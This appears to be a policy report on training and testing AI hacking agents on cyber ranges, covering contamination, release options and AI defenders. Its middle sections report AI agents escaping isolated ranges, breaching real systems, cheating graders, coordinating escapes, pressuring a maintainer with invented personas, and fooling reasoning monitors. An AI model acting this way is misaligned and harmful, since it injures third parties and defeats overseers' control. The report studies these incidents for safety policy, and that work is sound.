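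Training on a range might equally make little difference to whether a model recognizes a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates awareness of being tested that comes from the task from awareness that comes from the environment. An instruction to take over a domain controller may reveal that it is a test however realistic the network is, leaving little for training to add.

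A researcher could measure without much difficulty whether training on ranges makes a model better at telling them from real networks. AISI already tests whether models can tell records of evaluations from records of real deployment. The researcher could run the same kind of test before and after training, using records from ranges and from authorised attacks on real networks. To see whether this awareness affects the score, the researcher would also have to compare the model's results on ranges it recognises with its results on ranges it doesn't.

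### How testers can keep scores meaningful

Held-out ranges are the most useful remedy, because a model can't have memorised a network that no developer has trained on. AISI commissions its own tasks and ranges partly because solutions to public CTFs are "effectively leaked online", as Ghanem put it. CAISI uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench with some private tasks, and it used private benchmarks built with universities and other federal agencies in an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models, according to NIST. NIST has also started a programme that keeps test data away from developers, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* lists its first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, not hacking.

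Testing a model on a private range can expose the range to the model's developer. If the model runs on the developer's servers, every file the agent reads passes through those servers, and the developer could keep the records and train on them unless the contract forbids it. Repeated testing also makes a range less useful as a test. Evaluators could reserve some ranges for final tests and retire them after a few uses, but large ranges are expensive to build.

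**Fresh variants** take less work. The evaluator changes names, addresses and passwords in the original range and compares the agent's scores on the two versions. If even one transcript shows the agent trying an old password on the new network, the agent has almost certainly seen the original, and no statistical test is needed. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends AI tools for reviewing large numbers of transcripts, and these tools could also look for passwords that an agent used before finding them.

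Disguising the attack route requires a new layout and new weaknesses. Ghanem warns that tools which generate ranges automatically tend to lose the coherent story of a real attack, in which, for example, a document on one part of the network describes another. A new layout may also be harder than the old one, so the evaluator would need an untrained model's score on both versions to tell whether a drop in the trained model's score comes from added difficulty or lost familiarity.

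**Canary strings** are unique markers that test designers put in their files so that developers can find and exclude those files from training data. OpenAI recommends strict filtering for them, along with password protection for published tests. They are easy to add and help prevent accidental training on a test, but they don't stop a developer from training on a range on purpose. A rewritten solution may also lose the marker. On a range, the designer should put canaries in the plans and solution guides, because an agent that found one on the machines could recognize that it was in a test. CAISI suggests that designers could share solutions only on request.

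Separating a vendor's training and testing work would address the overlap that comes from having the same people design both. The vendor could assign a different team to each, never reuse an attack path from a test in a training product, and record which customers have received which ranges. SpecterOps advertises neutrality towards AI developers, but its datasheet describes no such separation. Bugcrowd provides tasks for both training and measurement. Customers can't easily check a vendor's internal arrangements, so an independent audit would make a promise of separation much more credible.

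If developers disclosed how their training tasks compare with a test, evaluators could judge how familiar the test is likely to be. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) gives an example for command-line tasks. It compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of tests, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. For ranges, a developer would also have to compare network layouts and attack paths, since two ranges can have the same solution without a sentence in common.

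Developers who don't want competitors to see such a list could give it to AISI or CAISI in confidence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that nobody can reliably detect or prevent training on test tasks. That is reasonable for public quizzes, but ranges are large, expensive and often made to order. A developer that has trained on one will usually have a contract, a log of the computing used and staff who remember it, so an evaluator who asks is more likely to get a useful answer.

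The practices that evaluators and laboratories describe address only part of this problem. CAISI's cyber tests allow agents to install software and visit approved websites but block the rest of the internet. Its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until March 2026. OpenAI blocked sites with solutions when it trained gpt-oss and says it will invest in privately written tests. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often test for cyber risks before adding safeguards, after adding them and again close to release. These practices help against leaked answers and refusals, but an evaluator would still need to ask which ranges the model had trained on.

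## What happened when agents practising attacks reached real systems?

In 2026, AI agents told to attack practice targets broke into real organisations' systems. The largest breach was at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nearly all the break-ins happened during tests, but some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach had first appeared in training runs.

The agents came to have internet access in different ways:

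| Case | Was internet access intended? | How the agents got it | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | No | They escaped from an isolated environment | Test |
| Irregular's environments, from January | No | A configuration mistake left it open | Test |
| AISI's ranges, July | Yes | AISI allowed it, and some agents used it beyond the task | Test |
| OpenAI, 20 September | No | An agent got around network restrictions | Training |

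### Why a realistic range is harder to seal

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests need controlled internet access because attack scenarios are less realistic without it. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. But this access also lets agents reach computers outside the range.

Realism also makes it harder for an agent to notice that it has left the range. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) points out that ranges commonly contain believable companies, so looking realistic isn't clear evidence that a target is real. An agent that has trained on hundreds of convincing fakes may be even more inclined to treat the next company as fake too.

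Testers also switch off safeguards to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in one such test more than 100-fold. A developer training an attacker would face a similar problem, since a filter that blocks attacks would also block the practice.

### The breach of Hugging Face

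In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the collection of 898 known vulnerabilities. In its first account, OpenAI described the setting as "a highly isolated environment", with network access only for installing software packages. The agents escaped the environment and searched for solutions to their tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

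Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery of its models' role. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Very hard tasks seem to have contributed a good deal to the intrusions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the grader also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the further intrusion didn't raise their scores.

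The same could happen in training, where some builders deliberately include a few tasks that the model can't yet solve. An agent may be most likely to look for a way out of the range during those tasks.

OpenAI had missed several warning signs, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During training runs in May, agents began exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI also found that agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often during one training run, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. It thinks this may have contributed to the breach.

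Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Information about what happened in training in May therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own investigation.

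### Break-ins from Irregular's tests

Irregular tests unreleased models for several developers. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but some of Irregular's capture-the-flag tasks were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic had contacted two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

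In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had also exploited a real website in an Irregular test, again because the names matched.

The Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, while writing in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran parts of that attempt.

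Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it revised that view and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It had also rerun parts of the Mythos 5 attempt with stronger hints that the targets were real. The hints made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A closed connection would have prevented the harm, but the model's judgement was a poor safeguard.

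The two companies' accounts don't fully match. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of the first three incidents. Irregular may be counting only the case with the shared name, which is the focus of its post. Irregular's account is also hard to check, and a critic told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

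### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes.

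AISI stressed that this was "not a case of a model escaping", because it had given the agents internet access. It told them which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that there was no legitimate solution. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond the task in some correctly configured runs.

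### What repetition in training would add

A training run repeats attacks far more often than most tests do. The illustrative run used earlier to estimate computing needs has 64,000 attempts. At the rate in Anthropic's first review (6 in 141,006), about three of those attempts would include a break-in, and the chance of at least one break-in would be 93%. In a test of ten attempts, the chance would be about 1 in 2,350. At the rate AISI observed (10 in 122), more than 5,000 of the 64,000 attempts would include unsanctioned actions.

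An estimate of anywhere from three to 5,000 isn't much use as a forecast. Anthropic reviewed every run in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not the connection was open, while all of AISI's agents had internet access. One agent, through sustained effort, also took most of AISI's 19 actions. On a well-isolated cyber range, the number might be zero until an agent finds a flaw in the isolation.

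After that it could rise quickly, because attempts aren't always independent. OpenAI's agents told one another how to get out, and some of AISI's agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Training on many copies of a range at once would give a discovery more chances to spread if the copies share any service.

The length of the attempts matters too. Irregular found incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's incidents came from runs with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Short capture-the-flag attempts would probably end before most agents got that far, but attempts on a 32-step corporate network might last long enough.

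Training can also change how likely an agent is to misbehave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments open to reward hacking. In simulated scenarios, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. It had not misbehaved to the same degree before this training. Anthropic also considers cyber tests unusually likely to produce such behaviour, because they favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles. Reinforcement learning on ranges would strengthen those habits unless the grader also penalised leaving the range.

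Two findings by Anthropic are evidence against the more alarming estimates. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL environments, and found no incidents as severe as the four already known. But many of those transcripts had nothing to do with attacks, and the search could have missed cases, as the first search did. Anthropic also found that the biased reasoning it saw in Mythos 5 did not become more common during RL runs.

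OpenAI's incident of 20 September happened while an agent was training on a web search task, not an attack. The agent was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it got around the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This was much less serious than a break-in, but it means that an agent can leave its environment even when it isn't practising attacks.

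OpenAI noted that its reward signal already penalised this behaviour. A penalty makes an action rarer only after the agent has tried it. The attempt does no harm on a sealed range, but if the range has a way out, the attempt may already have reached someone else's computer.

Stopping the run also took longer than planned. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an alert came within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

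### What the laboratories paused

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both sets of evaluations and most of the RL training were running again. Some high-risk environments remained paused until they could be manually reviewed, and others until the software that detects escape attempts was improved. Anthropic had to adapt that software so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it.

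OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned RL run remained on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system's security further. According to reports dated 27 September, the pause was still in force. OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model involved.

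AISI still allows internet access on its ranges, but its staff must now justify each use. It is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

### The cost of running a range safely

Anthropic now asks outside testers to cut off all connections by default except the one to the model. It also asks them to verify the isolation before every evaluation, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task can be solved. Testers are also asked to tell the model explicitly what it must not access, and to monitor it throughout. A trainer would have to repeat much of this work each time they changed the range's layout or weaknesses.

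OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, though this varies a lot. The earlier upper limit on the cost of 64 attempts at AISI's 32-step range was $96,000, so monitoring at that rate would add at most about $19,000.

Monitoring is also harder on a range than elsewhere. Irregular explains that ordinary security tools flag most of what an agent does there, because its job is to attack. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Someone also has to be available at any hour to stop a run, which may involve several hundred copies of the network.

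Anyone who receives a range has to arrange their own monitoring and incident response, because a copy of the network doesn't include them. In the Irregular cases, neither the company that built the tests nor the developer that used them knew the connection was open. A university group with a downloaded range would have to check for open connections itself. Using a weaker model wouldn't remove the danger, since the Claude models needed only basic techniques to break into poorly protected systems, and a small open-weight model trained to attack might do the same.

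## Should realistic ranges be shared or restricted?

Whether to share a realistic range depends mostly on what comes with it. A developer or institute can, with little risk, publish how it built a range and how models scored on it. The case for restriction is strongest for large, varied collections of networks that include graders, fast resets and recorded attacks, because these are the hardest things for someone training an attacking agent to produce. A single realistic network adds much less to what anyone can already download, and the better reason to keep it private is that publishing it would spoil it as a test.

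### The case for restriction

The argument for restricting realistic ranges depends on four claims: that practising on one makes a model a better attacker, that what the model learns works on real companies' networks, that people who would misuse the range have nothing comparable to practise on, and that keeping the range private would keep it from them. If any of these is weak, restriction achieves less.

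There is good evidence that practice helps AI agents attack single machines, but little that it helps them attack networks. Training has raised open-weight models' scores on single-machine tasks by up to 28 percentage points, but nobody is known to have trained a language model on one realistic network and tested it on another. Frontier models' results don't show how the models gained their abilities. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had beaten a well-secured range with no deliberately planted way in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. If general training produced most of that improvement, restricting ranges would have done little to slow it.

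Zero Energy is also the best recent evidence on whether success on a range carries over to real networks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought the range might be more secure than many live networks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range lacked the human defenders, cloud services, real users and outdated systems found in many real networks, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords. A router mistake also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to block at the start.

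There is some evidence from a real network too. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which ARTEMIS, a team of AI agents, did better than nine of ten human testers on a university network of 8,000 machines. In the paper's own experiments, an agent took over a realistic company network using only default passwords, reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools. Real companies also reuse passwords and leave default ones in place, so a model that had practised looking for these mistakes would probably find some outside the range. However, the agent set off thousands of alerts despite instructions to be stealthy, and practice on an unguarded range would not correct that.

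Attackers can find substitutes for a single network, but not for a large collection of them. Anyone can download Game of Active Directory, which has five machines, or MHBench, an open-source platform with networks of 2 to 30 machines. Hack The Box offers larger practice networks to its customers. Someone who has all of these gains only one more layout from a newly published range.

Building a range is another option, but it is slow. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and it had help from SpecterOps and the NCSC. Someone training an attacker could build a hundred networks in far less than the 40-plus years one team would need at that pace, because not every network has to challenge the best models in the world. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite projects that use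 language models to generate ranges from written descriptions or to speed up their design. But expertise is still scarce. Ghanem thinks few realistic ranges exist partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, which he considers a good use of their time.

Restricting realistic ranges would affect some groups much more than others. Government hackers would hardly be affected, because they can hire people to design their own. Universities and small companies would mostly obey the restriction and lose access. The restriction could seriously hinder criminal groups that have money for computing but no range designers, though nobody knows how many such groups exist. Private ranges can also leak once customers have copies.

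### The case for sharing

Sharing a range lets other researchers check what its owner reports. Outsiders can repeat Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments on MHBench, which is open, but not those on the two most realistic networks. Those networks belong to a company called CYBER RANGES, and the researchers leave out machine names to meet its confidentiality terms. Checking matters even when experts have worked on a range. The NCSC had helped review Zero Energy's security architecture, but the range still had the router mistake.

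The main objection is that publishing a range spoils it as a test. This can happen even if a model hasn't trained on the published material. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Dante, a 15-machine network from Hack The Box, one team of agents captured 19 of 27 flags, the highest score in the study. The researchers then discovered that the agents had looked up published solutions, and only 14 of the flags could be verified. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI avoided this problem on Zero Energy by turning off the internet. But that wouldn't help against a model that had trained on the range. Other researchers can check a range freely only once its owner no longer needs it for testing.

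Smaller evaluators could also test models themselves if they had a realistic range, because the tests are no longer very expensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts a full attempt on the 32-step range, The Last Ones, at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460, which a university group could afford. Sharing would also save each group months of scarce expert time building its own range. But every new user would have to isolate and monitor the range properly, and the break-ins of 2026 show that even specialist companies failed to do this. An evaluator could avoid most of that risk by using a range that someone else runs.

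Defenders could use shared ranges to learn what an attack by an AI agent looks like. Ghanem suggests searching the logs of agents' attempts for patterns that a company could watch for. But the logs can be risky to share, because the agent's own record of a successful attack is what someone needs for supervised fine-tuning. The defender's records, such as alerts and network traffic, would be much safer to publish because they show what to look for without the agent's reasoning or most of its commands.

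Many organisations may have more basic problems than a lack of ranges. After the Zero Energy result, Haigh advised them to remove unnecessary internet access, fix vulnerabilities within hours, protect administrator accounts and practise responding to incidents. He acknowledged that none of this was new. A company that still uses default passwords would gain more from changing them than from training a defending agent.

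### How well AI agents defended ranges

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the most detailed public experiment on AI defenders in realistic ranges. They call a range "dynamic" if other agents change it during the attack, for example by closing connections or replacing passwords. Ordinary ranges are static, meaning that no other agents change them during the attack.

They first measured attackers on three kinds of undefended networks. On Hack The Box's networks, Claude Opus 4.5 captured all five flags in a two-machine lab in 77 minutes, and Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags on Dante in about eight hours. Opus 4.6 also captured 67 of 164 flags (41%) on eight MHBench networks, with an hour for each. It eventually took control of both networks from CYBER RANGES. One represented a technology company with about 20 machines, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15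 machines between them.

The researchers then added defenders to two MHBench networks and both CYBER RANGES networks. (Hack The Box's platform doesn't let customers install a defender.) Opus 4.6 was always the attacker, and the defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model for companies that want to keep their data on their own servers. The defenders knew the layout of the CYBER RANGES networks, had administrator passwords for every machine and started 30 minutes before the attacker.

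| Network | What the AI defended | Attacker's result with no defender | Against Opus 4.6 | Against alias2-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | One machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| | Every machine | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| MHBench, 30 machines | One machine (three choices) | 20 of 30 flags | 18, 20 and 21 | 18, 20 and 20 |
| | Every machine | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Technology company | Whole network | 11 of 13 machines found | 6 | 11 |
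| Two organisations | Whole network | 16 machines | 0 | 0 |

(The 16 machines include some outside the two organisations.)

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise this as cutting the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but that range covers only the better defences. When an agent defended one machine out of 30, the attacker still captured 60–70% of the flags, about as many as with no defender. On the technology company's network, alias2-mini did not change the number of machines lost.

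The perfect scores on MHBench are also less impressive than they look. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked incoming connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. The study counted captured flags and didn't subtract points for lost service, so defenders scored well by cutting off the whole network. A real company could stop most intruders this way, but it would also lock out its customers and employees.

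The defence of the technology company's network is more informative because the defender did something sensible and still lost. Opus 4.6 replaced all the passwords in the company's main login system but left the default passwords on the monitoring software, which had recorded the commands that set the new passwords. The attacker logged in to the monitoring software, found an administrator's new password in the records and took over the domain. The defence tripled the time this took, from about 4 hours to 12. A human security team watching the network might have used the extra eight hours to stop the attack.

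Alias2-mini detected the same attacker after about 20 minutes instead of two hours. But it didn't replace the passwords, and four hours in it locked itself out of its own machine.

On the network with two organisations, Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and fully blocked it 16 minutes later. Alias2-mini also lost no machines, although it put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network. The researchers credit the network's existing protections, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

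Time may also explain part of this. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take both organisations, and it took only three machines in its first session, which lasted just over four hours. The defended sessions lasted less than five hours against alias2-mini and less than seven against Opus 4.6, though the researchers ended them because the attacker had stopped making progress. They also report only one session for each defender on each of these networks, so luck could have played a large part.

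Three of the researchers work for CYBER RANGES, and most of the others work for Alias Robotics, which shares its name with the smaller defending model, alias2-mini. They have commercial reasons to present dynamic ranges and small defenders favourably, but they describe the model's failures in detail.

### Does training both sides favour defence?

The researchers wrote instructions for existing models rather than training agents on the networks, so the experiment shows what a model can already do as a defender, but not how much it would improve with practice.

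Most of the successful defence was hardening, which means closing ways into a particular network by changing passwords, restricting connections and removing unnecessary permissions. Hardening protects that network whether the attacker is a person or a model, and it produces no attacking skill that anyone could steal. A company can also harden its network without a cyber range, though it might use one to check that the changes don't break anything.

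Training a defender means adjusting a model so that it responds better to attacks, ideally on networks it hasn't seen. This doesn't require training an attacker. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) trained small defending agents in the first two CAGE challenges, which simulate a network of 13 machines. The attackers followed fixed rules and learned nothing during training. One headed straight for an important server, and the other explored each part of the network first.

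To speed up the defender's learning, the researchers occasionally showed a language model recent moments when an intrusion had spread to another machine. They asked it what the defender should do, such as remove the intruder or restore the machine. The defender earned a small bonus whenever it chose the recommended action. After training, the researchers discarded the language model and kept the defender, a small agent that can respond quickly and doesn't send data to an outside company.

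In CAGE, the defender loses points for compromised machines and for disrupting legitimate work, so a score closer to zero is better. In the second challenge, against the attacker that headed straight for the server, the new method scored −61.3 after 100,000 steps, compared with −89.7 for standard reinforcement learning. When training ended at 300,000 steps, the scores were −17.9 and −21.5. The method sped up training considerably but produced only a slightly better defender against that attacker. The final difference was larger against the exploring attacker in the first challenge, where the new method scored −9.7 and standard reinforcement learning scored −27.7.

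These scores measure defence better than MHBench's flags because they also account for disruption. But the researchers tailored the language model's instructions to each attacker's behaviour, which a real defender wouldn't know in advance. They also worked only in simulation, and the skills agents learn there often fail to carry over to other networks.

A defender that has practised only against fixed rules may fail when an attacker changes its methods. The obvious remedy is to train an attacker alongside it, so that each keeps adapting to the other. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an extended version of CyberBattleSim in which joint training produced defenders that coped better with sophisticated attackers. They also cite work in which a mixture of training methods produced particularly capable attackers. Joint training can evidently improve both sides, so any assessment of it should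 count the stronger attacker as well as the better defender.

The attacker might even gain more, because repeated practice against a competent defender would reward it for avoiding detection. A range that includes an active defender and penalises detection is therefore a better test than a static range, but also more dangerous to publish.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that dynamic ranges will stay difficult because attackers and defenders can both use better models as they appear, but they didn't test this with successive generations of models. In earlier work they cite, researchers found no statistically significant difference between the performance of attacking and defending agents in attack-and-defence CTFs, which is some evidence for balance in a small exercise. In a real organisation, the defending model needs administrator rights and the trust of the people who run the network.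 A hospital may therefore take months to approve a new defender, while a criminal can use a better attacking model the day it becomes available.

A hospital has an advantage over attackers because it knows its own network and can train a defender on a copy of it, while an outsider normally can't train an attacker there. A shared range built for everyone gives the hospital less of this advantage, and a leaked copy of its own network would give the advantage to the attacker. So the range that would help an organisation most is one it should keep private.

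### Who could train an attacker on a shared range?

A downloaded range is useful for training only to someone who also has a model they can train. Open-weight models meet that need, and by July 2026 the best of them were good enough to learn from a realistic network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) evaluates a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release. On a range called The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then, averaged 11 steps, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

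Kimi K3 did much worse at developing attacks on software. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its own choosing. The most capable models did so on about 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in either test.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it initial access. Such an attacker doesn't need a range at all, which weakens the case for restriction. But the same result means that a range could now make the model worse to face. If it really finishes one attempt in ten, 57% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures, so reinforcement learning would have something to work with even without credit for intermediate steps. (One success in ten is a rough measurement. The true rate could be below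 1% or above 40%.)

In a July analysis published before it tested Kimi K3, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on standalone hacking tasks. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than standalone tasks.

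Kimi K3's result on the range fits that estimate. It averaged 17 steps in July, close to Opus 4.6's 16, which implies a lag of about five months. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, suggests the gap may be smaller on some networks. In tests by the company Vals on two imitation corporate networks, an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of tasks and OpenAI's best cyber model, available only to trusted partners, completed 81%. This doesn't contradict AISI, because the share of tasks completed isn't comparable with time behind the frontier.

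Neither estimate shows how good an open model could become after practice. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Someone with a good collection of ranges might shorten the lag. But AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

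The cost of computing is less of an obstacle than the upper limit of $96,000 for 64 full attempts on The Last Ones suggests, because that figure is based on a much higher price per token. At AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, 64 attempts would cost about $2,900. A training run of 8,000 attempts (1,000 groups of eight) would cost about $370,000, plus the cost of updating the model and running many copies of a 20-machine network. Many companies and some criminal groups could pay that, but most individuals could not.

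A lack of expertise would probably exclude more people than the price. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues are security researchers and ran only one network at a time, but eight of their ten runs with one set-up on Dante ended early because connections dropped or tools froze. Someone running hundreds of copies for weeks would need to handle such failures automatically, or the training software would treat a dropped connection as a failed attack.

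Supervised fine-tuning on recorded attacks avoids most of these difficulties. For a group with little money or engineering skill, a few hundred recorded attacks on different networks would be more useful than the networks themselves. An owner who publishes a range should therefore decide separately whether to include recorded solutions, and should usually leave them out.

### Options between full release and secrecy

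Range owners have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table compares the main possibilities. Its entries are judgements, since nobody has measured the effect of different release policies.

| Option | What other researchers can do | What someone training an attacker gets | Effect on the range as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish methods and results | Judge the design, but not repeat the test | Design ideas | Very small |
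| Release a less faithful version | Repeat simplified experiments | Some practice, of uncertain value | Small if the attack route is different |
| Offer hosted access | Repeat the test under supervision | A limited number of attempts | Moderate, because users can keep records |
| Give copies to vetted users | Repeat and modify the test | Nothing, unless a copy leaks | Grows with each copy |
| Release after a delay | Everything, but late | Everything, but late | None until release, then total |
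| Release immediately | Everything | Everything | Total |

Range developers already use several of these approaches. AISI published a technical report on Zero Energy that describes the network's defences, the models' results and the test's flaws. It plans to correct the starting position and test other companies' models, so it has a strong reason not to release the range while it is still in use. MHBench is an open platform. CYBER RANGES let outside researchers use its networks and publish their results, but not details that would identify the machines.

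Testers should at least publish their methods and results. A useful report would list which defences were active, what counted as success, how many attempts the model had, and which mistakes the testers found afterwards. If AISI had not disclosed the router mistake, readers would have believed that the Astra models broke into Zero Energy from the position AISI intended.

Less realistic versions of a range suit research on learning methods and small defending agents, as Martinez and colleagues' work in CAGE shows. Simplifying the range is a weaker safeguard with language models, but a simplified version could still leave out working attack code and replace the real software with imitations.

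With **hosted access**, users connect to a range run by its owner. This works well for outside checks because the owner can limit attempts and handle isolation and monitoring. Users could still save successful attacks for fine-tuning, but a low limit on attempts means they can collect only a few.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had hosted access to Hack The Box's networks, so they couldn't inspect the machines, collect system logs or add a defender. Hack The Box had also discontinued an attack-and-defence service that other researchers had used, so nobody can now repeat those experiments. An owner who offers hosted access for research should at least provide system logs and promise to keep old versions running for a stated period.

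Such a service also needs good separation between users, agents and the machines that host the range. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' attacking agents got stuck, they sometimes attacked the platform underneath the range. One attacker found the defender's instructions, which included administrator passwords, on a computer they shared and used them to bypass the defence. The researchers then moved the two sides to separate machines.

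**Giving copies to vetted users** makes sense when they need to change the network, such as a national agency that tests models or a university team that studies defence. The owner could require proof of isolation, forbid training models on the range without permission and put unique markers in each copy to help trace a leak. These conditions would do more to stop careless users than dishonest ones. The owner would also need to check the licences for any commercial software on the range and, before sending a copy abroad, check whether export rules cover its attack tools.

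**Delayed release** is attractive because a range loses its value as a test of frontier models once they solve it reliably. The Last Ones is getting close to that point, since by August 2026 the best publicly released closed models completed it in six or seven of ten attempts. But a range that is too easy for frontier models may be about the right difficulty for training the best open-weight models, which lag by 4 to 7 months. Releasing The Last Ones as soon as closed models master it might therefore make it available just when it is most useful for training an open one.

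A better time to release a range would be when open-weight models also complete it almost every time and so have little left to learn from it. Releasing it would still carry some risk, because it could help someone train a smaller, cheaper model. But by then, anyone who wanted to attack a similar network could download a model that could already do it.
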